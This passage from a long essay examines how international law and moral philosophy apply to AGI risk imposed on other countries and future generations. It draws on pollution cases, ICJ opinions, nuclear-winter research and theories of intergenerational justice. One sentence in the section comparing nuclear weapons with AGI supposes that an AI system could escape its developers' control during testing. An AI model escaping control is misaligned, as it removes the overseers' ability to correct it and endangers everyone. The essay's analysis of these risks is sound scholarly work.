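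The United States claimed about $2.1 million, including interest. In 1938 the arbitrators awarded $78,000, about 4% of that, for damage to land, and rejected the claims for livestock and businesses. In 1941 they ruled that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state. This rule applied only if the injury was serious and the evidence was "clear and convincing". The arbitrators held Canada responsible for the smelter even though a private company ran it. They let the company keep operating, but only under controls. Under temporary rules from 1938, for example, it had to cut its emissions if a recorder near the border measured too much sulphur dioxide for an hour in damp daytime air.

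The arbitrators knew of no earlier international ruling on air pollution, so they borrowed from disputes between members of federations. In one, which concerned danger rather than damage, the Swiss canton of Solothurn had persuaded the federal court to close a shooting range in neighbouring Aargau that endangered Solothurn's territory. Aargau planned improvements, but Solothurn wanted all the danger removed. The court thought this went too far and let the shooting resume once the improvements were finished, because a range near a border needed no more precautions than one in the middle of a canton.

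On this view, a state has to protect its neighbours to the same standard as its own people. That would do little for foreigners exposed to AGI risk. Extinction would kill Americans and Kenyans alike, so a government that was reckless with its own citizens' lives would still meet that standard.

The International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court for disputes between states, applied a similar idea outside pollution in *Corfu Channel* (1949). Dozens of sailors had died when British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning. The judges wrote that every state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" for acts that violate other states' rights. A government that hosts AI labs would find it hard to deny knowing about a danger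 that the labs' leaders have described in public.

*Pulp Mills* (2010) was about mills that Uruguay had authorised on a river it shares with Argentina. The ICJ held that Uruguay should have notified Argentina first, but found no proof that Uruguay had failed to control the pollution. It did not order Uruguay to dismantle anything. The court also held that general international law may now require an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that could do significant harm across a border.

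The ICJ extended the duty furthest in its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that the duty protects the global environment as well as individual countries, even though climate change results from the combined activities of every country. This rejected some governments' argument that the duty covered only direct harm from one country to another. The court also held that a state can break its obligations even if no damage follows, because damage matters only when another state claims reparation. That holding is probably the most useful part of the opinion for anyone worried about AGI, since no state could claim reparation after human extinction.

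### What a careful state has to do

The duty requires due diligence, which means taking reasonable care rather than guaranteeing a result. According to the ICJ, governments must pass and enforce laws that bind private companies. They must also look for evidence about a danger, assess risky projects beforehand and, where necessary, notify and consult the states that might suffer. Rich states with capable governments owe more care than poor ones. All states owe more care as the possible harm becomes more likely or more serious, so the duty should be very demanding for the United States if it applies to AGI at all.

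The International Law Commission is a UN body of lawyers that drafts rules for states. Its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) cover lawful activities that are very likely to cause significant harm abroad, and those with a "low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm".

The commission included unlikely disasters because it judges a risk by its probability and severity together. Suppose a factory has a 50% chance each year of doing $2 million of damage across the border, and a dam has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $10 billion. The expected damage is $1 million a year in both cases. A rule that covered only likely accidents would exclude the dam, though a burst dam is much harder to recover from. The articles set no minimum probability, but they require that a properly informed observer could have recognised the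 risk. This is close to Oberdiek's standard, and the risk of extinction from AI by 2100, which superforecasters put at 0.38%, seems to meet it.

Under the articles, a government must assess such an activity before authorising it. If the assessment finds a risk to other states, the government notifies them and waits up to six months for their response. If the states cannot agree on precautions, the government may go ahead, but it must still take the other states' interests into account. Other states therefore cannot veto the activity, which avoids the problem of paralysis.

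Six months would be a long wait for an AI lab, since Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Governments may also withhold information that is vital to national security or would reveal industrial secrets. This exception could cover most of what Kenya would want to know about a frontier model.

The articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them, as their former special rapporteur recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). The United Nations' *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on them. Judges can still use the articles to decide what due diligence requires, and the ICJ cited the commission's commentary in its climate opinion.

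The no-harm principle is closer to negligence than to Fletcher's rule, because a state that takes due care owes nothing for harm that happens anyway. In 2025 the ICJ declined to treat the polluter-pays principle as part of the law on climate change, although it left open the possibility that strict liability was developing. A 1972 treaty on damage by space objects, which has no equivalent for AI, matches Fletcher's treatment of plane crashes almost exactly. A state that launches a satellite pays for damage on the ground even if nobody was careless, but pays for damage to another state's satellite in orbit only if it was at fault.

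### The argument that states must already regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. They rely on precaution and the right to life more than on the no-harm principle. Their argument has six steps:

1. AI might cause human extinction. Nobody knows how likely this is, but experts cannot rule it out.
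2. When a threat is serious or irreversible, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. This is the precautionary principle, as governments worded it in the Rio Declaration of 1992.
3. The principle applies to dangerous technologies in general, not only to environmental damage.
4. It requires states to act and does not merely allow them to.
5. The right to life obliges states to protect people from foreseeable threats, including threats from private companies and threats to people abroad.
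6. States must therefore regulate AI development and cooperate with each other in doing so.

This argument probably holds even though extinction is uncertain. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, expects states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life, even if nobody dies. The ICJ likewise holds that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards "plausible indications of potential risks". Warnings from the people who build AI surely count as plausible indications.

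Some human rights bodies have required more. In 1997 the European Court of Human Rights rejected a claim by people living near a Swiss nuclear power station because they had not shown that they faced a specific and imminent danger. Druzin and colleagues cite a more recent case in which the Human Rights Committee considered the threat to islanders in Australia from rising seas over 10 to 15 years. But the committee found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect them. Governments could also argue that they still have time to protect people from AGI, though the argument would be weak if AGI arrives within a few years.

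A state also has to do less when the evidence of danger is weaker. The ICJ called the standard for climate change "stringent", in part because science has established the danger beyond dispute. Experts still disagree about whether people could ever lose control of AI. A disputed risk like this seems enough to require governments to study the danger, inspect labs and warn other countries, but it's less clear that it requires them to stop the labs.

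Lawyers also disagree about how far precaution extends. Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety that extend it beyond the environment. They acknowledge that a World Trade Organization panel called its general status unsettled in 2006, and that some scholars still confine it to the environment. The ICJ's climate opinion partly supports them, because it makes precaution a guide to how much care states owe, though not a separate duty. Druzin and colleagues would also like to require developers to prove that their models are safe before selling them, but they concede that this reversal of the burden of proof lacks enough international support. The ICJ refused to reverse the burden in *Pulp Mills*.

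Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis object that regulation would sacrifice assured benefits to prevent speculative harm. Druzin and colleagues reply that "cost-effective" means choosing the cheapest way to reduce a risk, not showing that the benefits exceed the costs. They add that even Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. This reply is convincing for inspections, which cost little compared with the danger. It is less convincing for a long halt, because even the cheapest way to remove a risk can cost more than it is worth.

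### Whether the harm crosses a border

The no-harm principle could strengthen the argument by specifying what states owe each other, but it may not cover every way AI could hurt people abroad. The International Law Commission limited its articles to harm from an activity's "physical consequences" to exclude the effects of states' economic policies. Mass unemployment caused by another country's AI would presumably fall outside them. A pandemic that an AI system helped to create would be physical harm, but it might begin with a downloaded file rather than with something physical crossing a border. Judges could use *Corfu Channel* to include such cases, because the court referred to other states' rights in general, but no international court seems to have done so for AI yet.

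Courts and states disagree about how far human rights law applies across borders. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states can be responsible for significant damage that activities on their territory cause to people abroad. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to let six young people in Portugal sue more than 30 other countries over greenhouse gases. The United States denies that the main treaty on civil and political rights binds it outside its own territory, and China has never ratified it. Druzin and colleagues answer that the right to life is also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined. That may settle whether the right exists, but it doesn't establish how far each state must protect people who live elsewhere.

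### Who is responsible and who could complain

It should be easier to connect a state to AGI risk than to climate change. The ICJ thought that judges could work out each country's contribution to climate change even though every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas only a few countries host frontier labs. The labs are private, but a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate them. If several states fail to do so, an injured state can pursue any of them, so the United States could not defend itself by arguing that China had also failed.

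A case would be harder if a company trained a model in one country and ran it in another, where thieves from a third country stole it. Each government could then say that the decisive mistake happened elsewhere. This objection matters most for reparation, which requires a "sufficiently direct and certain" link between a state's breach and the damage. A state that only wants another state to start inspecting its own labs would not have to prove that link.

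The ICJ held that countries owe their climate duties to the whole international community, so even an uninjured state can demand that another stop breaching them, though it cannot claim compensation for itself. The same reasoning seems to apply to a danger to the entire species. Kenya could therefore argue that the United States must regulate its AI labs, even if Kenyans face no more danger than anyone else.

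Finding a court would be much harder. The ICJ can decide a dispute only if both states consent, and neither the United States nor China accepts its compulsory jurisdiction. The *Trail* arbitrators could rule on the smelter because Canada had agreed to arbitration. Druzin and colleagues prefer human rights bodies partly because these already hear complaints, but neither the United States nor China lets individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on climate change. The opinion would not be binding, but it would make it harder for governments to claim that they have no duties to other countries.

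### Neighbours who pollute each other

Reciprocity was important in the law that became the no-harm principle. The *Trail* arbitrators noted that an American company might one day damage Canadian interests, so both countries gained from a rule that compensated proven damage and rejected exaggerated claims. This possibility was realistic because a copper smelter in Northport, a few miles inside Washington State, had once released about 70 tons of sulphur a day.

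Reciprocity helped decide *Missouri v. Illinois*, one of the American cases the arbitrators relied on. Missouri asked the U.S. Supreme Court to stop Illinois from polluting the Mississippi River. The court refused, partly because Missouri was also polluting the river. The ruling is consistent with Fletcher's view, since neither state was imposing a risk much greater than the one it faced.

In another of these cases, *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper Co.*, smelters in Tennessee were damaging forests and crops in Georgia, and the arbitrators mention no pollution going the other way. The Supreme Court held that Georgia did not have to accept money for the damage and could insist that the fumes stop, even if that did its own citizens more harm than good. This goes further than Fletcher, who gives the victims of a one-sided risk damages but not necessarily an injunction. The court's eventual order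 was more cautious and only required the fumes to be reduced enough to make damage much less likely.

Climate change lies between these cases. Every state contributes to the danger and suffers from it, but in very different proportions, and the ICJ expects more from the states that have emitted the most and are most able to cut back.

A state without AI labs faces a risk from those labs but imposes no comparable risk in return. Kenya emits some greenhouse gases, and a disease that starts there could reach the United States, but these risks are tiny beside even a 1% risk of extinction from American labs. Some countries without leading labs are less clearly bystanders. The Netherlands makes machines that produce advanced chips, and Taiwan makes the chips, so both help create the risk.

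The lack of reciprocity strengthens Kenya's complaint but weakens its position in negotiations. Canada could accept limits on the smelter at Trail partly because it might one day want the same limits on an American smelter. Kenya has no AI labs that it could offer to restrain in return.

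## Nuclear winter and countries outside the arms race

Kenya had nothing to bargain with during the nuclear arms race either. The United States and the Soviet Union threatened to destroy each other, while most other countries had no nuclear weapons and no say in whether anyone used them. In 1983, American and Soviet scientists calculated that a nuclear war between the two countries could also starve people thousands of miles from any explosion. The nuclear arms race is probably the closest historical parallel to a race for AGI, because the two rivals endangered everyone else as well as each other.

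### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear weapons dropped on cities would start huge fires, and burning buildings, plastics and oil give off black soot. Rain removes soot from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but a very intense fire could drive some of it into the stratosphere, above the weather. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise further, and winds would spread it around the world. It would leave the ground colder, darker and drier for years, and it would destroy ozone, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) describes simulations of a large war in which ozone losses peak at about 75%.

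Robock, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *How fear of nuclear winter has helped save the world, so far*, summarise a study of the resulting famine that Lili Xia led in 2022. The researchers put different amounts of soot into a climate model. They fed the changes in temperature, sunlight and rainfall into a model of maize, rice, soybeans and wheat, and the changes in the ocean into a model of fisheries. They then estimated how many people each country could feed by the end of the second year, after stored food had run out. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.)

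| War | Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Killed by the bombs | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India–Pakistan | 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| India–Pakistan | 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| India–Pakistan | 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| India–Pakistan | 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
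| India–Pakistan | 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| US and allies–Russia | 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The largest war includes attacks on seven countries: the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. About 2.1 billion people lived in them in 2010, the year the study uses for population. Even if all of them starved, there would be

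5.3 − 2.1 = 3.2 billion

famine deaths in other countries, or 60% of the total. The same sum for the largest war between India and Pakistan, which had about 1.4 billion people, gives at least 1.1 billion deaths elsewhere. The true number would probably be much higher, because the cooling is worst in the far north. In that scenario the food supply falls by 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan, but by 82% in China and 79% in the United States.

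These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that international trade in food stops. In the model, ending trade would leave about 5% of people, or 350 million, without enough food even if there were no war or soot. Fewer people go short in the smallest war, because people are assumed to eat half the grain that would have gone to livestock. If people ate all of that grain, wasted nothing and shared food equally across borders, there would be enough for everyone even after the largest war between India and Pakistan. Many of the deaths in neutral countries would therefore depend on what food exporters did as well as on the war. But sharing could not prevent mass starvation after the US–Russia war, which cuts the world's food supply by 77%.

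An earlier study that Robock and colleagues describe did include trade. It found that, after the smallest war, trade and reserves could largely make up for the first year's losses, but that by the fifth year wheat and maize supplies would be down by more than 20% in 71 countries with a combined 1.3 billion people.

### The dispute over the soot

The original 1983 calculation was more extreme, with land temperatures falling to −20°C about a month after a large war (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024, *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*). But it modelled a single column of air and left out the oceans, which release heat and soften the cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued that the result would be much milder, an idea that became known as "nuclear autumn". A few degrees of cooling can still ruin a harvest. In the 2000s, researchers returned to the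 subject with models that could simulate a whole decade, and found that the soot would stay up for years. One of these studies found that a large war would cool the planet by 7 to 8°C.

The main challenge since then has come from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018) covers the smallest war in the table. It simulated the fires themselves and got 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual 5 million. But nearly all of the soot stayed below about 12 km, where rain soon removed it, and there was no nuclear winter. When 5 million tonnes were instead placed higher up, the climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies, so the disagreement is mostly about fire and smoke rather than climate.

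Robock and two colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a fire in an area with less to burn than a crowded Indian or Pakistani city. The team also left out the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses in rising smoke. More recent modelling suggests that smoke from a firestorm needs this heat to reach the stratosphere.

A third group, at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, found more cooling than Los Alamos had. Robock and colleagues count this study among those that confirm their results, but Scouras and colleagues point out that the cooling the group found ended sooner.

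In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at weapons laboratories have doubted it. Ross suspects that the laboratories' interests influence their conclusions. That may be so, but on the other side, Robock and colleagues campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, and neither side's motives are evidence of how high smoke rises.

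The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an independent review that Congress requested, did no modelling of its own and mostly avoided judging which studies were more credible. It concludes that scientists understand the climate fairly well but know much less about fires in modern cities, ecosystems and how people would respond. It also considers smaller wars more plausible than many earlier researchers did. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, less than half the number behind the estimate of 5.3 billion deaths. Fewer warheads don't necessarily mean proportionally less soot, because the targets matter too. In Xia's scenarios, 500 weapons used on South Asian cities produce 47 million tonnes.

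A reasonable reading is that a large war aimed at cities could well cause a global famine, but nobody can say with confidence how many people would die. The Los Alamos result is a good reason to doubt the figures for a small war, but it provides little reassurance about a war with dozens of times as many weapons, each several times more powerful.

### Mutual deterrence and its bystanders

Under deterrence, each rival avoids attacking because the other could destroy it in return. The danger between the United States and Russia is therefore roughly reciprocal, like the danger between labs A and B. A neutral country is in the position of bystander C.

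Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of the largest war in the table. About 4.6 billion of the study's 6.7 billion people live outside the seven target countries, and at least 3.2 billion of them, or 70%, would starve. On average, each would face a yearly risk of death of at least

0.7 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 1,400,

which is seven times the limit that Britain's safety regulator normally applies to members of the public.

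Some countries without nuclear weapons help create the danger of nuclear winter, but they are not always the ones most exposed to it. Germany and Australia rely on American weapons for protection, and Germany allows the United States to keep some on its soil. Yet Australia is one of the countries the resulting famine would affect least, since it could still grow plenty of wheat. Many African countries have no part in deterrence but depend on imported food.

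Supporters of deterrence can reply that it has benefited neutral countries by preventing a third world war. If so, it might satisfy Hansson even though the risk is one-sided. But the Second World War killed roughly 75 million people, most of them from countries that were fighting. Even if all the dead had been from neutral countries, deterrence would have to prevent more than 40 wars of that size for every large nuclear war it led to before those countries benefited overall. This calculation depends on the famine estimate. If very little soot reached the stratosphere, neutral countries would be in much less danger, and deterrence might benefit them overall.

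### What countries without the weapons did

In May 1984 the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania appealed to the nuclear powers to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons, and then to reduce their stockpiles. They repeated the appeal in the Delhi Declaration of January 1985, which cited nuclear winter as a danger even to countries far from the explosions. The leaders complained that a small group of men and machines in distant cities could decide everyone's fate. This is close to a complaint about nonreciprocal risk, except that they asked for an end to the danger rather than compensation.

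The Soviet Union suspended its tests from August 1985 to February 1987, but the United States kept testing. It is hard to know how much the appeal contributed to the Soviet decision. India, which had tested a nuclear device in 1974, declared itself a nuclear power in 1998. A war between India and Pakistan is now the standard example of a regional conflict that could cause famine in other countries.

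The science may have had more influence than the appeal. Ronald Reagan mentioned nuclear winter in a 1985 interview, and Mikhail Gorbachev later called the research "a great stimulus" to act. Robock and colleagues credit it with helping to end the arms race, after which the world's stockpile fell more than sixfold. But they are describing their own influence, and the Cold War was ending for many other reasons. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the research only strengthened the case for preventing war through deterrence. Nuclear winter also gave each superpower a selfish reason for restraint, because even an unanswered attack could have ruined the attacker's harvests.

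In the 1990s, non-nuclear states turned to the International Court of Justice. The World Health Organization asked it in 1993 whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful, and in 1994 the UN General Assembly asked about threats to use them as well. In July 1996 the court rejected the first request as outside the WHO's responsibilities but answered the second. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful. The court could not say whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges agreed unanimously that states must pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament in good faith and conclude them.

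Nauru, a small Pacific island state, had argued that the law of neutrality protects a country from damage that drifts across its border as well as from invading troops. The court held that neutrality applies whatever weapons the warring states use, but it did not settle whether neutrality covers this kind of damage. The court also recognised the no-harm principle as part of international law. The opinion gave campaigners a legal argument, but it wasn't binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued to enforce the duty to negotiate. The court dismissed the cases two years later without deciding whether anyone had broken that duty.

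Neutral countries then tried to create new international law. At conferences in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014, diplomats from over 100 countries heard about research on nuclear war, including its effects on farming. Robock and colleagues say that many of the diplomats learned there for the first time how a distant war could affect their own countries. In 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans making, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. It came into force in January 2021, and 68 states had ratified it by mid-2023. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, so the treaty mostly binds countries that had no nuclear weapons. It has not removed any weapons from those nine states, though it may make nuclear weapons less respectable over time.

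The latest effort is a UN scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which Ireland and New Zealand proposed, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security. The General Assembly approved it in December 2024 with 144 countries in favour, while Britain, France and Russia voted against. Its 21 members will report in 2027 on how a nuclear war would affect the climate, health, farming and economies worldwide. The UN says its last comparable study dates from 1988. New India Abroad's *Indian-origin scientist joins UN panel to assess nuclear war impact* reports that one member, Manvendra Dubey, works at Los Alamos. Because that is the sceptics' main institution, his membership should make any agreement the panel reaches harder to dismiss.

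### How far the comparison with AGI goes

A nuclear winter would normally begin with a decision to attack. Robock and colleagues warn that a malfunction or human error could also start a nuclear war, but governments have kept nuclear weapons since 1945 without using them in war again. It may not be possible to keep AGI unused in the same way, because a system could escape control while its developers were testing it. The threat of retaliation, which may deter a government from launching missiles, can't prevent an accident. A promise never to use AGI as a weapon would not protect countries outside the arms race from one either, so any agreement would have to cover how companies build and test AGI.

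The difference between a deliberate nuclear attack and an AGI accident matters less to people outside the race. Americans and Russians would die in the attack itself, but a Kenyan who starved in the nuclear winter that followed would be the victim of a side effect, as in an AGI accident. Both risks are nonreciprocal for the Kenyan, regardless of intent.

AGI might also benefit neutral countries much more than nuclear weapons do, by bringing them new medicines and greater wealth. Nuclear weapons offer them little beyond whatever peace they preserve. A country with leading AI labs could therefore offer other countries something in return for the risk, though existing promises don't guarantee them anything. But the worst outcome of AGI is human extinction, which is worse than the largest nuclear war in Xia's study, where more than a billion people survive and could rebuild.

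Countries outside the AI race may have more influence than countries without nuclear weapons did. The nuclear powers did not need permission or money from countries like Kenya, but AI companies want customers abroad, and governments can require them to meet safety rules before selling there. A large group of countries might influence the companies this way, though one small country could do little alone.

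They have also begun earlier. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), before any AI catastrophe had happened. But they may have less time. Ross traces the campaign behind the nuclear ban treaty to 2010, so the campaign took about seven years to produce a text and over three more to bring it into force. Several people who build AI expect the danger sooner than that.

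## Future generations and the limits of reciprocity

People born in 2150 can't endanger us, and they can't hold conferences, draft treaties or go to court over the risks we take today, as countries without nuclear weapons could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes a permanent imbalance of power in which we can use up resources that later people will need, but they can't affect how well our lives go now. Some philosophers think later people could still wrong us after our deaths, perhaps by ruining our reputations, but that is hardly comparable to a risk of death. Every lasting danger we create for later people is therefore nonreciprocal under Fletcher's test.

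### Too strict, or irrelevant

That verdict covers dams, mines, nuclear waste and almost anything else that lasts. We could build very little if later people had a right to be free of all these dangers, but Fletcher gives the victims of a one-sided risk a claim to compensation, not a right to stop the activity. Because it can be cheap to provide for distant victims, the test does not rule out too much when money can repair the harm. Suppose a waste store might do $1 billion of damage in 200 years. A fund that earns 2% a year after inflation would grow about 52-fold by then, so about $19 million today would pay for all the damage.

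The test gives the same answer for every risk we impose on future generations, because people who aren't born yet can't impose any risk on us. Among people alive today, it separates ordinary driving from blasting. But for people born in 2150, the risks from a footbridge and a leaking reactor are equally one-sided, and we can tell them apart only by the size of the danger. Future people's inability to endanger us doesn't exclude them from the test, since a newborn baby can't endanger anyone either and still has just as strong a claim against a reckless driver.

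Theories that base justice on shared practices face a similar difficulty. Reglitz's *The Practice Independence of Intergenerational Justice* calls duties to future people an "insurmountable litmus test" for such theories, because people who never meet have no practices in common.

### Repaying our predecessors

Reciprocity can extend to future generations if people may repay a benefit to someone other than the giver. *Theories of intergenerational justice* (Gosseries, 2008) sets out this theory, which the philosopher Brian Barry had examined earlier. In this theory, we owe something to the next generation because we received something from the previous one, and we must pass on at least as much as we inherited. The inheritance includes knowledge, institutions and the environment as well as wealth. The obligation is like a rule that hikers must leave a shared mountain hut as clean as they found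 it.

An obvious objection is that gifts don't create debts of this kind. Someone who finds a cake on the doorstep doesn't owe the next passer-by a cake. Gosseries suggests that a generation that consumes its inheritance does wrong by free-riding, like a passenger who travels without a ticket on a railway that others paid for. But if we owe our predecessors for what we inherited, a government that acts on this theory must assume that we can have debts to the dead, which many citizens don't believe.

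The theory also gives a first generation no duties, since it inherited nothing. Gosseries points out that every generation is the first to have whatever it invents. The theory therefore gives us no duty to pass on AGI, since we did not inherit it. However, earlier generations did pass a living species down to us, and anyone who risks its extinction puts that inheritance at risk.

*Climate Change and Justice between Nonoverlapping Generations* (2015) raises a different objection, that indirect reciprocity demands too little to explain why we must do more about climate change. One weakness is that people who inherit a badly damaged planet need only pass on a badly damaged planet.

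Extinction also raises a problem about population size. Suppose eight billion people inherit $800 trillion, or $100,000 each, and the next generation will have only four billion. They might owe that generation the same total, or the same amount per person, which would be $400 trillion. Gosseries (2009), in *Three models of intergenerational reciprocity*, uses changes in population as one test of such theories. If there is no next generation, the amount owed per person adds up to zero, so a generation that caused human extinction would have met its obligation in full. If it owed the same total, it would have failed completely, but the only people to whom it could have owed that debt are dead. The case against extinction then depends on debts to the dead, which are the most doubtful part of the theory.

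Gosseries separates the question of whether humanity should continue from the question of how to treat later people fairly, given that humanity probably will continue. Indirect reciprocity is mainly an answer to the second question.

In *Fairness on the Day after Tomorrow*, the political theorist Edward Page (2007) considers two other versions of reciprocity, mutual advantage and fair play. Under mutual advantage, justice is a bargain that benefits everyone who joins it, so we have no obvious reason to bargain with people who can offer us nothing. Fair play requires those who benefit from a joint scheme to do their share, and it can support duties to conserve resources. But we would not owe these duties directly to the unborn, so fair play gives them no complaint of their own if we gamble with their existence.

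### Rawls's savings and Barry's criticism

Rawls worked out principles of justice by imagining people who choose the rules of their society without knowing their own place in it. For justice between generations, he supposed that these people all belong to one generation but don't know which, and must decide how much each generation should save for the next. Under his "just savings" principle, people must save until just institutions are secure, and then preserve them.

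The choosers in Rawls's original position can't benefit from what they save for later generations, so Rawls had to explain why they would agree to save. *Justice Across Generations* (Gentile and Sacconi, 2026) traces how his answer changed. At first he assumed that the choosers cared about their descendants, as heads of families would. Barry objected that a principle of justice can't depend on natural parental feeling. Rawls later dropped the assumption and asked the choosers to pick the principle they would want every earlier generation to have followed.

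Barry's wider criticism is that people can have claims of justice even if they can't help or harm anybody. Gosseries illustrates the point with a woman born with several disabilities who will give society less than it gives her. Few of us think this reduces what she is owed.

This is a strong objection to basing all justice on an exchange of benefits, but a much weaker one to Fletcher's test, which compares the risks people impose on each other. The unborn do badly if justice depends on exchange, because they have nothing to offer us, but they do well under Fletcher's test because they endanger nobody.

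Rawls's principle is not much help with extinction, because he mostly assumed that the number of future people would stay constant. Suppose a generation can take a gamble with a 90% chance of doubling everyone's wealth for good and a 10% chance of killing everyone. People born later would exist only if the gamble succeeded, so they might well be glad that their ancestors took it. The choosers' best reason to forbid the gamble is that they might belong to the generation that takes it and loses. That reason concerns only the people alive at the time, not those who would have been born later.

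Christie Hartley, whose work Gentile and Sacconi introduce, bases duties to the future on the respect that citizens owe each other now. Citizens share the project of maintaining a society of free and equal people and expect later people to continue it, so being faithful to one another means not wrecking it. On this view, imposing a risk of extinction can be wrong, but the people the risk-taker lets down are again contemporaries.

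### A policy that seems to wrong nobody

Rights might do better than reciprocity, since a person can have rights without giving anything in return. But the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous, makes it hard to say whose rights a long-term policy violates.

Suppose a country must choose between a cheap and an expensive store for toxic waste. The cheap store will leak after 200 years, and the ten million people then living nearby will die at 60 on average. With the expensive store, ten million people would live there and die at 80 on average. The cheap store therefore seems clearly worse, by 200 million years of life.

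But the choice also affects who is born. It changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, and a couple who conceive a month later will have a different child. The European Commission estimated, for example, that more than a million babies may owe their existence to Erasmus, a programme that sends students abroad. After 200 years, probably nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other.

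Maria, who lives near the cheap store, dies at 60 after a good life. If the government had chosen the expensive store, she would never have been born, so the leak has not left her worse off. The same is true of all her neighbours, so the policy seems to have wronged nobody, although nearly everyone would call it bad. Page's *Intergenerational Justice and Climate Change* finds the same difficulty in climate policy, because the measures that would reduce the danger also determine who will be born to face it.

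Some philosophers accept that such people have no complaint. Others redefine harm. On a threshold account, we harm people if we cause them to live below a level that everyone is owed, even if they would not otherwise have existed. If that level includes a life of at least 70 years, the government has harmed Maria. Her claim also fits Fletcher's test, since she imposed no risk on the people who chose the cheap store.

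A threshold alone misses some harms, though. If the leak reduced people's lifespans only to 75, none of them would have a claim. By that standard, a thief who steals a rich man's car has not harmed him either, since the man still has plenty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore considers a combined definition, under which we harm people if we leave them either below the threshold or worse off than they would otherwise have been.

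Parfit doubted that it matters whether the same people exist in both outcomes. He imagined two medical programmes that would prevent the same number of children from having a certain disability. One treats fetuses during pregnancy, and the other tests women before they conceive and asks carriers to wait two months while they have treatment. Cancelling the pregnancy programme would leave particular children worse off, but cancelling the preconception programme would make nobody worse off, because the women who waited would have had different children. Parfit thought the programmes were equally worthwhile, and this seems right to many people.

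None of this applies to anyone already alive. A child born this year can expect to live until about 2100, and a developer who endangers that child can't reply that the child would not otherwise have existed.

### Victims who never exist

A threshold can explain Maria's complaint because she exists and dies too young. Extinction is a harder case because it leaves no later people to fall below any threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that a theory based on future people's rights may give us no reason to prefer a world where everyone flourishes to a world with no people. The same reasoning is attractive on a smaller scale, since a couple who decide not to have children don't violate the rights of the children they could have had.

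Even so, a sudden extinction always has victims, namely the people it kills. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns makes them central in *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She examines four reasons for objecting to extinction:

1. Millions of possible people would never get to live.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People who are already alive would be hurt or killed.
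4. Living through it, or knowing it was coming, would be traumatic.

Finneron-Burns is a contractualist, so an objection must come from someone the act affects. People who never exist can't object, and civilisation is not a person. She therefore accepts only the third and fourth reasons. On this view, it matters a great deal how extinction happens. If everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered, it might not be wrong. Killing eight billion people against their will would be a terrible wrong, even if they had planned to be the last generation.

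Contractualists have a good reason to leave out people who might have existed, although a critic could reply that nothing in contractualism requires it. If life is a benefit, perhaps possible people could object to a principle that denies it to them. But then every couple who stopped at two children would have to answer the objections of a third child, and of many more. Leaving possible people out avoids that result, but it also means that the loss of humanity's whole future counts for nothing in itself.

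It's also not obvious what would count as extinction. In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns observes that philosophers use that word in many ways. If AI systems killed everyone but could themselves think and value things, humans would be extinct but rational life would continue. That would weaken the second reason on her list, but not the third or fourth.

### The lost future

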